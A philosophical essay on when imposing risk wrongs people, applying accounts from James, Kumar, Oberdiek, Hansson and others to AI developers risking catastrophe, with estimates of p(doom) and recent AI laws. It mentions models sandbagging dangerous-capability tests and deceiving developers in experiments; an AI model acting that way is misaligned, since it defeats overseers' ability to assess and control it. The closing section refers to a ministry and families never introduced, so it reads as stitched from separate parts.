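The philosopher Aaron James bases the complaint on Joe's prospects. By pulling the trigger, Bill raised Joe's chance of dying from practically zero to one in six. James argues that everyone has a basic interest in avoiding such risks, especially when they cannot control them. Bill could have respected this interest by letting Joe choose whether to put the gun to his own head.

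This explains why it matters that Joe was asleep. But a rotten branch above a sleeping man can also raise his chance of dying without wronging him. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, object that James describes the control Joe lacks but doesn't explain what is wrong with Bill having it instead. Another difficulty arises if the gun was jammed, because Joe was then never in real danger, yet Bill, who thought the gun worked, still seems to have wronged him.

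Rahul Kumar, whose answer to the non-identity problem Floris adopts, considers a drunk driver who speeds past you and hits nothing. In Kumar's view, people on a road may legitimately expect drivers to keep the danger within limits that everyone could reasonably accept. The drunk driver violates this expectation, and so treats you as someone whose safety he need not respect. This insults you whether or not he hits you, just as Joe would have been insulted even if the gun had jammed. Careful drivers stay within the limits, so on Kumar's account they wrong nobody.

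But Kumar's account does not specify where the limits are. A village could have a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour or 60. Until something determines which limit its residents may reasonably expect, the account implies only that drivers may not impose unacceptable risks.

Kumar also writes that the drunk driver has "taken your life in his hands". This idea is central for the legal philosopher John Oberdiek, who argues that someone who imposes a risk on another person claims an authority over that person's life that belongs to that person alone. It is the authority to decide which options the person has, and people need a range of reasonably safe options to run their own lives. Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying traps where someone might walk. Even if the walker never steps on a trap, she has fewer safe paths than before.

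A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, objects that risks limit people's options only metaphorically, because victims of pure risks sometimes have as many choices as before. Joe seems to be one of them, since he made no choices while he slept and the danger was over when he woke. The objection is weaker against Oberdiek's point about authority, because Bill did treat Joe's life as his own to risk.

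Ferretti (2016), in *Risk imposition and freedom*, also appeals to options but does not rely on the claim about authority. She understands freedom as the range of actions open to a person without impediment, and argues that imposing a risk reduces it. Suppose a chemical plant makes a riverside path dangerous. People can still walk there in the evening or go to work the next morning, but they can no longer count on doing both. In principle, one could measure this loss without asking how anyone feels about it. Ferretti thinks this would make it easier to decide when a risk is legitimate and how to share risks fairly.

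Ferretti's account has the same trouble with Joe as Oberdiek's. It also treats Bill too much like the rotten branch, because if both give Joe a one-in-six chance of dying, both threaten the same options. Ferretti does connect freedom with the respect that people owe one another as moral agents, but how much freedom Joe loses does not depend on whether anyone showed him disrespect.

### Unchecked power

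Maheshwari and Nyholm think these accounts leave out power. They start from the republican idea of freedom, on which people are unfree, or "dominated", if someone else can interfere with them at will and with impunity, even if that person never does. The usual example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he wants. The slave is still unfree because the master could change his mind.

The two main cases come from newspaper reports. In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing there and slashed their tyres. One of the cars had nearly run over a couple's ten-year-old son. The husband did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and his wife complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in the test. Companies had moved their tests to Arizona from states such as California to avoid stricter rules, and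 no law required them to consult residents.

In the second case, cleaners for Amazon in San Francisco complained in March 2020 that contractors had sent them to clean offices used by people with COVID-19. The contractors had not told them about the infections, while Amazon had fully informed and protected its technical and financial staff. A cleaner in a similar position at Citigroup said she would have stayed away if she had known, and asked, "So who guarantees my safety?" She did not catch the virus, and the boy in Chandler was unhurt, so both faced only a pure risk. In Tempe, near Chandler, however, an experimental self-driving car killed a woman.

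Maheshwari and Nyholm find three features of domination in these cases. The companies have power that residents and cleaners lack. The residents and cleaners depend on the companies' decisions, because escaping the danger could mean moving house or losing a job. They also have no control over how the companies use their power. Domination explains their resentment better than the other accounts do. The cleaners objected both to the danger and to someone else deciding they would face it without even telling them. If that is right, giving people a say in the decision would remove part of the wrong even if the danger stayed the same.

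An employer may already dominate its cleaners before any virus arrives, in which case the wrong might lie in the job and not in the risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that the risk extends the employer's power to the cleaners' health, which it did not control before. They have more difficulty explaining why it can be wrong to expose children to risk. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and the ethicist Julian Savulescu called this "genetic Russian Roulette". The girls plainly had a complaint, but republican freedom is an ideal for relations between adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that imposing a risk may be wrong for different reasons in different cases.

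Their account also doesn't fully explain what was wrong in Joe's case. Bill had unchecked power over Joe as soon as he stood over the bed with a loaded gun, but pulling the trigger made what he did much worse. One could reply that using such power is worse than having it, but the obvious reason is that using it might have killed Joe, and that reason has nothing to do with power.

### The connection with harm

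Most people would say that Bill acted wrongly because he could have killed Joe. Maheshwari builds a theory on this answer. She argues that risking Joe's death is wrong because killing him would be wrong, even though Bill did not kill him. On most other accounts, imposing a risk is wrong for some reason apart from the harm that might follow. One of her reasons is that the worse it is to cause a harm, the worse it is to risk causing it, other things being equal. For example, killing someone is worse than breaking his finger, and risking his death is worse than risking a broken finger.

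Parr and Slavny have a similar theory. They hold that Bill acts wrongly because he raises the probability of the facts that would make killing Joe wrong, such as the violation of Joe's right to life. Maheshwari objects that this does not work for every such fact. Suppose Bill wants Joe dead, and his intention is part of what would make the killing wrong. Pulling the trigger does not make this intention any more likely, because Bill already has it. She therefore appeals directly to the general moral fact that killing is wrong.

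Maheshwari allows that Bill's act may be wrong for several reasons at once, so her theory can be combined with the others. Her theory also suggests that Bill wronged Joe. Killing Joe would have wronged him in particular, so it is natural to think that risking his death wrongs him too.

But the connection with harm does not determine which risks are acceptable. In one of Maheshwari's examples, you may offer a starving man food that has a very small chance of giving him food poisoning, but not food that will almost certainly do so. Making him ill would be equally bad in both cases, and only the probability differs. Most actions carry some probability of harming someone.

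### The risks of ordinary life

A woman who drives to work exposes every pedestrian on her route to a small chance of death. An airline does the same to the people whose houses its planes fly over. Hardly any of these people have agreed to this risk, and the driver could not ask them all. If everyone had an absolute right not to be put at risk by others, driving and flying would be wrong, and so would lighting a gas stove in a block of flats. The philosopher Shelly Kagan raised this as a problem of paralysis. If it is wrong to harm people, it must also be wrong to do some things that only risk harming them, but nearly everything we do carries some such risk.

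One solution is to allow people to impose any risk up to a threshold, such as one in a million. Nozick doubted that a theory of natural rights could draw this line in a principled way. Small risks also add up. If a thousand activities each expose the same person to a one-in-a-million chance of death, her total risk is about one in a thousand, even though each activity is within the limit.

The estimates may also be wrong. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* makes the point that, for people outside a field, the possibility that the experts are mistaken may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose engineers calculate that a machine has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone nearby. But there is one chance in a thousand that their calculation is badly wrong and the true figure is one in 10,000. This possibility alone contributes a risk of

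1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

which is a hundred times the engineers' figure.

A more basic problem is that a threshold leaves out why someone imposes a risk. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, imagines people who drive less cautiously than usual to rush a badly injured person to hospital and save them from chronic pain. This seems right, although it slightly raises the danger to pedestrians. Driving the same way only to make someone's pleasure more intense would be wrong, even though the pedestrians would face the same danger. Similarly, if Bill's gun had ten million chambers, the risk to Joe would be below almost any threshold, but Bill would still be wrong to point it at him. Thresholds are more useful to regulators, because inspectors can check whether a dike meets a numerical standard such as the Dutch one for floods.

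Courts usually ask instead whether someone took due care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Let B be the burden of taking a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss that the accident would cause. A person who omits the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

For example, suppose a $200 brake repair would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a pedestrian. If we value a life at $10 million, the expected loss is $1,000, which is more than the repair costs, so a driver who skips it is negligent. Bill is at least negligent, since he only had to give up a moment's fun to avoid the risk.

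Under a standard of due care, drunk driving can be wrong and careful driving permissible. But Hand's formula takes no account of who gains from the risk and who bears it. For example, a company might store explosives on a residential street and take every precaution the formula requires. If moving the explosives would cost more than the expected harm, then under the formula the company may leave them there and keep all the profit while the residents live with the danger. A second review in Jotwell, of Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk*, criticises scholars for often treating this kind of cost-benefit balancing as the only sensible way to decide which risks people may impose.

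### A fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts that people have a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning a right that other considerations can override. He calls the question of when they override it the "exemption problem". He answers that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

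Hansson's test requires that each person gain from the system of risk-taking and that the system be fair. Drivers endanger one another, but each of them gains from being able to drive, and people who have never owned a car still benefit from buses, deliveries and ambulances. The company's profits, however, cannot make up for the danger to residents who get nothing from the explosives. Joe likewise gains nothing from a practice of playing Russian roulette on people who are asleep. The test also requires fairness because an arrangement could leave some people slightly better off while others took nearly all the benefits and faced none of the danger.

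How much the residents benefit from the system depends on how one describes it. The company can say that its explosives are part of a modern economy, which benefits the residents enormously, while the residents can say that the system is just the explosives store on their street, which hardly benefits them. One sensible approach is to judge the smallest practice that people could give up without losing the rest. The economy would survive if the company moved its explosives, so the company has to justify keeping them on this street. Similarly, people could give up drunk driving and still have roads, so the benefits of roads don't justify the risks of drunk driving.

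Understood this way, Hansson's answer also supplies the limits that Kumar's account needs. Pedestrians may expect drivers to take the precautions that make the shared risks of the road worthwhile for pedestrians too. Due care is then part of the system, but it is no longer the only thing that determines whether exposing someone to a risk wrongs them.

Exposing people to risk may still wrong them even if they benefit from it. The cleaners earned wages, and the residents of Chandler may one day be safer because of the tests. Maheshwari and Nyholm therefore add to Hansson's test the condition that the arrangement must not involve domination. Applied strictly, this condition could bring back the problem of paralysis, since they concede that even someone throwing a frisbee in a park may dominate passers-by a little. They suggest this is a real reason against playing frisbee, but that the benefits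 outweigh it.

That claim is strange when applied to frisbee, and it may be unnecessary. Ordinary drivers have some power over pedestrians, but traffic law limits how they may drive and punishes violations, and pedestrians can vote for the people who make the law. The companies testing cars in Arizona faced far fewer such checks.

The accounts can be combined into a working test. Except in an emergency, imposing a risk on people is unjust if the first condition below and at least one of the others hold. The seriousness of the injustice depends on how bad and how likely the possible harm is, as we would expect from Maheshwari's theory.

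1. The people exposed could suffer serious harm and cannot easily avoid the danger. James's account supports this most directly. Oberdiek and Ferretti support it because such a danger narrows the choices people can safely make.
2. Those who impose the risk leave out precautions that the people exposed may reasonably expect. This follows from Kumar's account and from the legal standard of due care.
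3. The risk is not part of a fair system that benefits the people exposed. This is Hansson's condition. Knutsson similarly thinks it especially objectionable when the person who decides also gets the benefit while someone else faces the danger.
4. Those who impose the risk decide alone, and the people exposed cannot contest the decision or hold anyone to account for it. Maheshwari and Nyholm support this condition, as does Oberdiek's claim about authority.

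## Whether AI developers wrong people by risking catastrophe

If developing advanced AI meets the test for unjust risks, AI companies owe it to the people exposed to reduce the danger or stop, and premise 2 is false for those companies. The first condition is easy to grant if the danger is real, because nobody could avoid a global catastrophe by moving or refusing to use AI. The dispute is about how real the danger is, whether developers take due care, who benefits, and whether anyone can hold developers to account.

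### The taxi at the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines riding in a taxi with two close relatives. The taxi reaches a canal bridge that has begun to lift for a ship, and the impatient driver asks whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5.

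Häggström notes three differences and thinks each makes Altman's duty of restraint greater than the driver's. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe, eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and the driver at least asks his passengers. The lack of permission counts against Altman, but it is less clear that the other two differences do. An unknown probability may be far below 1%. Adding people multiplies the possible benefits as well as the possible deaths, so each person still has to compare their own risk with their own benefit. A powerful AI system may offer them much more than five minutes.

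OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the paper's date, and no catastrophe followed. The outcome is some evidence that the risk was small, but, as with the gun that did not fire, it does not settle whether the release was wrong. That depends on what OpenAI could have known beforehand.

Häggström finds a precedent in the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely, but the report on the question called further work "highly desirable". In 2023 OpenAI similarly concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that these risks needed more research. Both projects went ahead. The people who ordered the nuclear test did not know, as we now do, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

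### The Faust parameter

No activity is completely safe, so Häggström asks how much risk of extinction would be acceptable. He borrows the term "Faust parameter", which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used in 2023 for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%. He argued that humanity faces many threats even without advanced AI, and that the hope of AI saving people from them is worth a risk of that size.

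Häggström does not give a figure for himself, but he warns against applying one separately to each new model. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem to be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude and Gemini too. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of n releases ends in catastrophe is

1 − 0.98^n

The total risk is 49.7% after 34 releases and 50.7% after 35. To keep the total for 35 releases to 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

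The risks are probably not independent, because much of the uncertainty is about things all the models share, such as whether current training methods produce systems that people can control. If the methods work, all 35 models may be safe, and each release without a catastrophe is a reason to lower the estimate for the next. In the extreme case, the first release would show whether the methods work, and the total risk would stay at 2%. But later models are more capable than earlier ones, so the safety of earlier models is poor evidence that later ones will be safe. The true total therefore lies between 2% and the result of the formula.

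A Faust parameter also describes only the risk that one person would accept. A mountaineer is entitled to take a 2% chance of dying on a climb, but not to carry someone else's child up the same route. Even if Aaronson's figure is reasonable for him, it doesn't justify a company in exposing other people to that risk.

### The burden of proof

Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages. He grants that others may dispute this, but argues that developers should have to show the risk is small before deploying a system. Regulators already apply a similar rule to new medicines and aircraft. There are good reasons to apply it to AI developers, who know the most about their systems and profit from releasing them, especially since the worst mistakes would be irreversible.

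Developers' main evidence is a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, testers rated each model from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The worst rating became the model's overall rating, which determined whether the company could release it. Häggström argues that such tests cannot show a model to be safe, because testers can try only a tiny share of the situations in which the model will be used. A capable model might also deliberately perform badly (sandbagging), and the company has to let its own staff use the model before anyone knows whether that is safe.

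He concludes that the procedure is "strictly speaking, useless", which goes too far for weaker models. If a model keeps failing at tasks much easier than seizing control of the world, it is more likely to be incapable than sandbagging. His objection is stronger against models that can already do most of what a takeover would require, and reliable tests matter most for those models.

The second condition for unjust risk concerns precautions that people may reasonably expect. Learned Hand's formula would require AI developers to take many such precautions. A measure that lowers the chance of everyone's death by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million a life, a company that omits it is negligent if the measure costs less than $80 billion. Someone who distrusts multiplying so small a probability by so large a loss might count each life at a hundredth of that value, but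 the company should still be willing to spend up to $800 million.

There is some evidence that developers and governments are not taking cost-effective precautions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts gave anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments continued existing practices, and a 12% chance if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. The study did not specify these efforts, so experts may have imagined different ones, and some would be up to governments. Still, if the experts are roughly right, sensible precautions could cut this risk by nearly half.

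### Whether the danger is too speculative

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics often dismiss catastrophic AI scenarios as speculative. "Speculative" can mean that the probability of harm is low, that the probability is unknown, or that nobody has shown how the harm could come about.

A low probability of catastrophe does not by itself excuse a developer. An airline wrongs its passengers if it skips a cheap safety inspection, even though the chance that any particular flight will crash is tiny.

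Not knowing the probability is no excuse either. Suppose Bill had not checked how many of the revolver's six chambers were loaded. As far as he knew, Joe's chance of dying could have been anything from zero to 100%. This hardly weakens Joe's complaint, since Bill should have checked or put the gun down.

The charge is most serious when it concerns an unproven mechanism. If Bill had pointed a television remote at Joe after reading that it could stop a heart, he would have shown contempt for Joe without putting him in danger, and nobody would want to regulate remotes because of what he did. Other people don't have to take precautions against a danger unless there is some credible evidence for it.

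There is more evidence of danger in the case of AI catastrophe than in the remote case, but less than in the revolver case. Researchers have seen models deceive their developers in experiments, and Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. Scribner also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Some steps towards a catastrophe have therefore happened, though not the decisive ones, so the danger is uncertain but no longer purely speculative.

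### What the estimates can show

Many people have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, often called p(doom). The largest survey, conducted in 2023, asked AI researchers how likely AI progress was to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%. Other wordings of the question in the same survey produced medians of 5% or, in one case, 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

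Newer estimates concern other outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Delphi study used a much lower bar. A financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, could count as catastrophic. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a figure from users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Individuals who have given estimates include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there.

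| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Time limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Experts (2026), if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Median 2% |
| Experts (2026), if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Median 10% |
| Delphi panel (late 2025) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
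| Metaculus users (March 2026) | AI causes extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | About 3% |
| Dario Amodei | "Catastrophic outcome" | None | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger (September 2026) | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |

None of these figures measures a frequency. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to Hubinger's estimate on the grounds that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the risk at 10–20% but says that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". The Delphi study describes its results as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

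The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. When organisers put a similar question to people who had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk at Harvard, the median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Expertise in machine learning doesn't guarantee familiarity with the arguments, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. Asking language models doesn't settle the matter either. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 of them and got a median of 10%, but they had probably learned that answer from what people have written.

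The estimates show that many informed people cannot dismiss the danger, and even the lower estimates are high by ordinary safety standards. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow. Such a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity, so an average person's chance of dying in one is at least 8 in 100,000, or about 1.6 in 100,000 a year over five years. This is above the Dutch limit for floods, which is 1 in 100,000 a year. If progress is rapid, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, and the average person's risk is at least 20 in 100,000 a year. The slow scenario, in which AI remains only a capable assistant to human workers, already looks unlikely. These totals cover all developers, so no single company is responsible for the whole risk.

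Company leaders' estimates also matter because they affect whether a developer can defend carelessness. Bill seemed to wrong Joe even if the gun was jammed, because Bill thought it worked. Similarly, a developer who believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe cannot defend carelessness by saying that the risk may turn out to be imaginary. A developer who believes the risk is negligible has a better defence, but only if that belief is reasonable given the evidence.

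### Consent and public opinion

Under the fourth condition, a risk may be unjust if those who impose it decide alone. Häggström first considers whether Altman needs everyone's informed consent, as a doctor needs a patient's. But a patient can refuse treatment, and if each of eight billion people could refuse a project that affects everyone, no such project would go ahead, and neither would most of the technology that has made people richer. Sven Ove Hansson, who proposed the test of a fair exchange of risks, thinks it would be wrong to call anything weaker "informed consent", because individuals could not opt out.

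Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand the subject. In 2025 he found neither condition met. He adds that transforming everyone's work and society without clear consent looks like an injustice even if AI causes no catastrophe.

He may be asking for too much. Voters have rarely, if ever, decided an election on aviation safety, but elected legislatures created regulators who can ground an aircraft, so the public has arguably authorised the risks of flying. A legislature could authorise AI development in a similar way. It is harder to see who could authorise the risk for the whole world. An American majority has the authority to accept a danger for Americans, but not for people in India or Nigeria, who would die in the same catastrophe.

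Opinion polls can undermine the claim that the public has tacitly given authorisation, though they cannot provide it themselves. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI is developing too fast, while 8% said it is developing too slowly. A company would struggle to argue from these figures that Americans have agreed to its present pace.

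The poll doesn't show what risk of extinction Americans would accept. People may want slower development because they fear for their jobs, and those who want it slowed don't necessarily want it stopped. They might also answer differently if a slowdown meant waiting longer for a cancer treatment. Using AI is even weaker evidence of consent, because people who avoid chatbots are no safer from a catastrophe than people who use them.

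### Whether the law checks developers' power

The charge of domination would be much weaker if developers had to answer to public authorities. Several American states have passed laws that take steps towards this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish such frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A law that Illinois passed in July 2026 goes further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

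These laws make it harder for a company to hide a danger, but a company that publishes a framework and reports incidents still decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The penalties are also small. The RAISE Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it covers.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 consists of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These commitments may well make the companies' systems safer, but they are open to the republican objection to the kind master, because a company that has only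 volunteered can change its mind.

The federal government can also go further and require developers to restrict access to their models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. So developers' power is not wholly unchecked, at least when the government wants to intervene. But officials used an export-control power, acted after Anthropic had released the models, and did not give the public a regular way to challenge a release.

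People outside the United States have even less control. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that nation-states find it hard to hold multinational technology companies accountable. International human rights law does not directly solve this problem. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the right to life clearly prohibits some deadly uses of AI, but this prohibition binds only agents of the state. Someone in Kenya who fears an American company's model must therefore hope that a government, most likely a foreign one, will regulate it. The new laws weaken the charge of domination much less for people elsewhere than for Americans.

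### Apocalypse insurance

Companies can sometimes make a risk acceptable by promising to pay for any damage, but after human extinction nobody would be left to receive the money. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore proposed that AI companies should have to buy "apocalypse insurance", which would pay each person in advance for the risk to their life. The price would rise with the danger, making reckless development unaffordable. Soares compares imposing massive risks without payment to theft, because the company keeps any gains while everyone shares any losses.

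One commenter tried to work out the price. He took a 0.38% risk of an AI apocalypse before 2100 from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. He valued the world at 20 times its yearly economic output, roughly $100 trillion, and spread the payments over 77 years:

0.38% × 20 × $100 trillion ÷ 77 ≈ $100 billion a year

This is only about $12 per person per year when divided among 8 billion people. The sum is low because, as the commenter acknowledged, the calculation leaves out the value of human life. If we value each life at $10 million, a 0.38% risk of death costs each person $38,000, or $304 trillion in total, about three years of world output.

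Soares also suggested that a company might pay partly in shares of the wealth its AI would create. The commenter objected that OpenAI could then promise humanity 91% of the universe instead of 90% and carry on as before. Without such an arrangement, however, the price of a 0.38% risk of destroying the world might stop a company from building a system that would almost certainly bring about a perfect world.

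A payment also does not give a company permission unless the other person accepts it. Some people would not accept a one-in-six chance of death at any price, so if everyone must agree, each person again has a veto. If a court sets the price instead, people receive money for a risk they never agreed to run. Bill would still have wronged Joe even if he had slipped a fair sum into Joe's pocket before pulling the trigger. Advance payment would make the exchange less unfair, but it would not replace public authorisation. Soares himself doubts that the world could run such a scheme and supports a global shutdown of AI development enforced by states.

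### A threat that is not palpable

Some libertarians deny that such a risk violates anyone's rights. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), the American economist Murray Rothbard held that a threat of aggression must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" before anyone may use force against it. He feared that governments could otherwise excuse any tyranny by pointing to vague future dangers. An AI catastrophe is not yet immediate, and developers do not intend one.

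Rothbard's rule concerns when people may respond with force, and a developer could wrong people before the danger became immediate enough to justify force. The rule also gives poor results when nobody can act afterwards. Suppose a neighbour stacks dynamite against your wall, on his own land, because he likes how it looks. You should be able to ask a court to stop him before he lights the fuse. Rothbard's worry is a good reason to require public evidence and proportionate measures, but it does not give developers a right to continue until the danger is obvious.

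### The defence from benefits

Bostrom writes that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, and a superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. If so, exposing people to the risk could be part of a system that benefits them, which Hansson's condition requires.

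About 170,000 people die each day, which is some 62 million a year, or 0.8% of humanity. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, and suppose we count only living people and weigh each death equally. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the current risk is 10% or more, a year of safety work might well achieve that. The benefits of superintelligence are therefore a reason to avoid long delays that achieve little, but they don't excuse leaving out effective precautions.

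The average also hides differences between people. An 85-year-old man has much to gain from rapid medical progress and fewer years to lose, while a healthy ten-year-old girl could wait another decade for the same treatments. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. Such a planner would weigh the man's interests against the girl's. A company that decides for both of them is in a different position because it keeps much of the profit.

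The benefits used to defend a risk must also depend on the activity that creates it. The company with the explosives could not appeal to the benefits of the whole modern economy. Similarly, an AI company cannot defend a hurried release by citing the benefits of AI in general, because people might get most of them from slower development or less dangerous systems. The defence is stronger if superintelligence is the only way to get a large benefit and further delay would hardly reduce the danger.

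Developers can add that they would die in a catastrophe too, unlike an owner who stores explosives beside other people's homes and lives far away. But the taxi driver would also die in the crash, and he still needs his passengers' permission.

### The defence from rivals

A developer may reply that stopping would achieve nothing because someone else would build the same system. Häggström lists this among the likely reasons why company leaders continue despite knowing the danger. Another is that each company believes it would be safer in charge than its competitors. Distrust of DeepMind helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Häggström replies that these reasons explain the companies' behaviour but do not excuse it. He compares the companies to players who always betray their partners in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player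 gains by defecting but all end up worse off if everyone does.

If a developer says only that others would do the same, the defence is weak, since a hired killer could say it too. It is stronger if a careful company really takes the place of a reckless one. Suppose a reckless company's system would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe and a careful company's 10%. If the careful company builds its system and the other gives up, the risk falls by half. But if both build one and the risks are independent, the total is

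1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%

So the careful company would have made the world more dangerous by joining the race. It could reduce the danger only by displacing its rival or making the rival's system much safer, for instance by sharing its safety research.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer that slows down for safety is at a competitive disadvantage unless outside rules bind its competitors too. This may excuse a company for not stopping alone, but not for failing to seek such rules. Ronacher (2026) reports in *P(doom)* that in September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to pace its development, and that Altman and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said they wanted to do so too. If they mean it, they could agree to remove much of the competition that each uses as an excuse. The excuse would then apply mainly to competition from companies outside the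 agreement, including those in China. Häggström doubts that Chinese leaders are any keener than American ones to destroy the world, so a developer that relies on this excuse should at least support an international agreement that would bind both sides.

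## Weighing a certain wrong against a small chance of mass death

If protection from an AI catastrophe is also a matter of justice, the ministry has to compare the families' claims with those of the people the research would protect. To make the case for the research as strong as possible, suppose that everyone alive, not only the ministry's own residents, has a claim of justice to that protection.

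Suppose also that the ministry owes $40,000 to one parent in each of the 10,000 families, a sum close to the average payment in the Dutch affair. The whole debt is then $400 million, and the research costs the same. It lowers everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a million, which averts 8,000 deaths in expectation. At an assumed $10 million per life, each person gains protection worth

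$10 million × 1/1,000,000 = $10

and all 8 billion people together gain $80 billion. In total, the research is worth 200 times as much as the debt. But the ministry owes each parent 4,000 times as much as the research would give anyone.

### Adding up every claim

Under full aggregation, claims of every size add up, so the ministry should fund the research. Someone who thinks a wrongful loss matters more than other losses of the same size can give the families' claims extra weight, but only a factor above 200 would change the result.

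Full aggregation doesn't especially favour AI safety, though. The research costs $50,000 per expected life saved, while Barrett's effective charities save a life for about $4,500. A ministry that could spend the money anywhere would have to give it to those charities rather than to the families or the research. The research would be a better use of the money than the charities if the ministry also counted the possible future people in the estimate that Schmidt and Barrett cite.

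Many philosophers reject full aggregation because of cases like this one from *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025). A bystander can stop a driverless train before it kills a man lying unconscious on the track, but stopping it will make the passengers late. She seems obliged to stop the train however many passengers there are. If delays added up, some number of them would outweigh the man's life. One explanation of why they don't is Nozick's point that persons are separate, so nobody suffers the combined delay. Similarly, nobody receives $80 billion worth of protection from the ministry's research, since each person receives $10 worth.

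### Comparing people's prospects

Contractualists typically compare individuals' claims one at a time and choose the option whose strongest individual objection is weakest. They disagree about how to measure a person's claim when the outcome is uncertain. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, measures it ex ante, by how much each option improves or worsens that person's prospects.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains Frick's view using Frick's example of three vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. The first vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. The third is certain to save 999,000 children and to fail for 1,000 whom doctors can already name.

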